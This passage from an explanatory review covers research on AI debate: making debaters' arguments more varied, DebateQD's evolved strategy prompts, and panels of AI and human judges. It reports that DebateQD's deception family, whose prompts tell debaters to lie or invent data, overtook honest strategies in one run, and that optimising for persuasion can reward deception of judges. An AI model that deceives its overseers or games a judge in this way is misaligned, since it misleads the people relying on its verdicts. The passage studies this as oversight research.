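The easiest remedy is to ask for variety. When Kim and colleagues asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible, between 45% and 82% of the main arguments were unique, depending on the model. But a typical model produced only about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made. Pooling all five models raised the share to 73.9%. The pool included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. Missing these rarer arguments matters in debate because the decisive objection may be one that few debaters would think of.

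Lai tried a similar instruction in debates, telling each speaker to introduce at least one new argument, example, mechanism, affected group or tradeoff. In the English debates, average similarity to earlier arguments fell slightly, by 0.023, and a separate judge model gave significantly higher scores for engagement and final argument quality. In the Chinese debates, similarity fell by almost as much, but neither score rose significantly. The speakers were ordinary chat models that had not been trained to win debates.

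Training may make models less responsive to instructions to answer from a given perspective. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism over collectivism. As training went on, the models increasingly chose that side even when the prompt told them to answer from the other. They rarely refused outright. More often, they could no longer tell which answer matched the requested perspective. Training them only to recognise the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and mostly left their usual preference in place.

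If the same happened in debate, a model that had learned to rely on the captain's log might struggle to argue from anything else, even on request. The risk is probably smaller for debaters, because self-play makes them defend both answers and the useful evidence changes with each story. An experimenter could test this by asking the supervised and fully trained debaters for an objection that doesn't mention the log, then counting the valid replies.

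Researchers have also changed the training methods. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes two existing variants of preference training. One gives extra weight to preferred responses that differ from the rest, and the other treats responses of similar quality as ties. Under the tie rule, training would not favor either of two speeches that left the judge 70.0% and 69.9% confident. Arnesen's graded targets already have much of this effect.

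### DebateQD and its seven families

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) builds variety into the search for winning strategies. Its method, DebateQD, evolves the debaters' prompts without changing the model's weights. DebateQD is a quality-diversity algorithm, which means it searches for good solutions in each of several categories instead of one best solution overall.

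The researchers began with 35 short prompts, five in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. One rationality prompt tells the debater to use statistics, an authority prompt tells it that it is god, and a deception prompt tells it to lie.

The prompts then competed in debates about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. Qwen2.5 models served as debaters and judge, and in each match the two prompts swapped both answers and speaking order. After every generation, a language model replaced the lower-rated half of each family with new prompts modelled on the remaining ones. The inept family kept its worst prompts instead, as a check on the method. The process ran for 20 generations.

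For comparison, the researchers had a model write the same number of prompts based on a sample of the originals, without any feedback from debates. The average embedding distance between prompts was 0.366 with evolution and 0.296 without it. Excluding the inept family, the evolved prompts also won more, with an average Elo rating of 544 against 412.

These distances measure how much the strategy prompts differ, and the speeches could differ much more or less than the prompts do. A debater told to use statistics and another told to flatter the opponent might both quote the captain's log. A single debater told to use logic might find a different objection in each of three samples.

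The average also covers every prompt from the run, not just the final ones. In one run, the rationality prompts grew from about 10 words to more than 200. Mixing short early prompts with long later ones could produce a large average distance even if the prompts within each generation were very similar.

The families guarantee some of the variety too. Prompts compete for survival only within their own family, so each family keeps its five places whatever the judge prefers, and the effective number of strategies, counted by family, is 7 in every generation. One of the seven families is deliberately bad, so it adds to the measured variety without helping a debater. The comparison prompts also came from examples of all seven families, so the families alone can't explain why evolution scored higher.

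The prompts within a family could still converge. The paper's appendix lists five deception prompts from each of generations 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The five from generation 0 are the family's original prompts, so the list probably shows the whole family each time. The original prompts are quite different, telling the debater to exaggerate its qualifications, claim false support, invent data, lie or manipulate. By generation 20, all five begin with "To convincingly win this debate" and tell the debater to present itself as the leading authority, or something very close to it. At least three also tell it to stress a consensus. The appendix cuts the prompts short, so they may differ more in their later sentences.

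This is a clear example of strategies converging under selection for winning, even though the system was meant to prevent it. The deception family also ended up close to the authority family, which a reader looking only at the labels would miss. But the judge's preferences may not be the only cause. The model that wrote new prompts had just read the survivors, and it could have produced near-copies even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Running the same process with randomly chosen survivors would separate the two effects.

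In an example run with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, the rationality prompts led at first, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations. The rationality prompts in that run passed a rating of 750, while the highest rating in the list of deception prompts is 663, so the list probably comes from another run. A lead that appears only at the end of one run could be temporary. Still, protecting every family from elimination preserves harmful tactics along with useful ones. The judge had to say only which view seemed right, and its prompt didn't mention verified quotes, so invented evidence may have been unusually effective.

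Higher-rated prompts tended to produce more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89 in a smaller run. That figure includes the inept prompts, which probably raise it. Reedi and colleagues advise against selecting for persuasion alone, because doing so can reward deception.

### Panels of judges

If debaters narrow their arguments to suit one judge, averaging the verdicts of several judges might help. In the earlier DPO example, a gap of 0.15 in the judge's confidence made the captain's log about eight times as common as the empty tanks. Adding a second judge with no preference halves the average gap and lowers the ratio to about three. If the second judge has the same preference as the first, the ratio stays at about eight.

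Averaging several votes from one judge reduces random errors but leaves the judge's consistent preferences in place. This applies to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where all eight votes came from the same model.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested panels on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Prompts gave the language-model judges either a true or a false belief about the general topic, and the researchers compared accuracy before and after the debate.

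| Judges | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| People, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, vote weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% |

The gains were statistically significant for people but not for the panels of Claude models. Most of the improvement among people came from the debate itself, since single judges also gained 16 points. Increasing the model panels from three judges to seven did not significantly change their final accuracy.

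Mixing models did help when the judges discussed the debate before deciding. Panels of seven judges from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion. Panels of seven Claude copies went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. In three-judge panels of copies, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, and a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In mixed panels, these rates were 19% and 26%.

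Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different demographic persona, so the benefit may not come from the models alone. The researchers didn't test voting with mixed panels, though voting would be the simplest way to turn several different judges into a training reward.

Better verdicts wouldn't necessarily lead to more varied arguments. The debaters in these experiments weren't trained on the panels' verdicts, so the effect of such training on variety is unknown. It could even favour safe arguments. Suppose a speech about the log leaves each of three judges 65% confident, while one about the tanks leaves one judge 90% confident and the other two at 50%. The speech about the tanks averages 63%, so it earns a lower reward than the speech about the log, despite having by far the stronger effect on one judge.

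The judges also have to differ in which arguments they prefer. The two that Arnesen's group compared ranked debaters almost identically, so averaging their judgments would probably have changed little. Kim and colleagues similarly tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models trained on human preferences and language models prompted to act as judges. All six tended to prefer essays whose main argument other writers had also used, in 59% to 75% of the debates for human essays and 62% to 72% for model essays. A panel of such evaluators would also reward the common argument.
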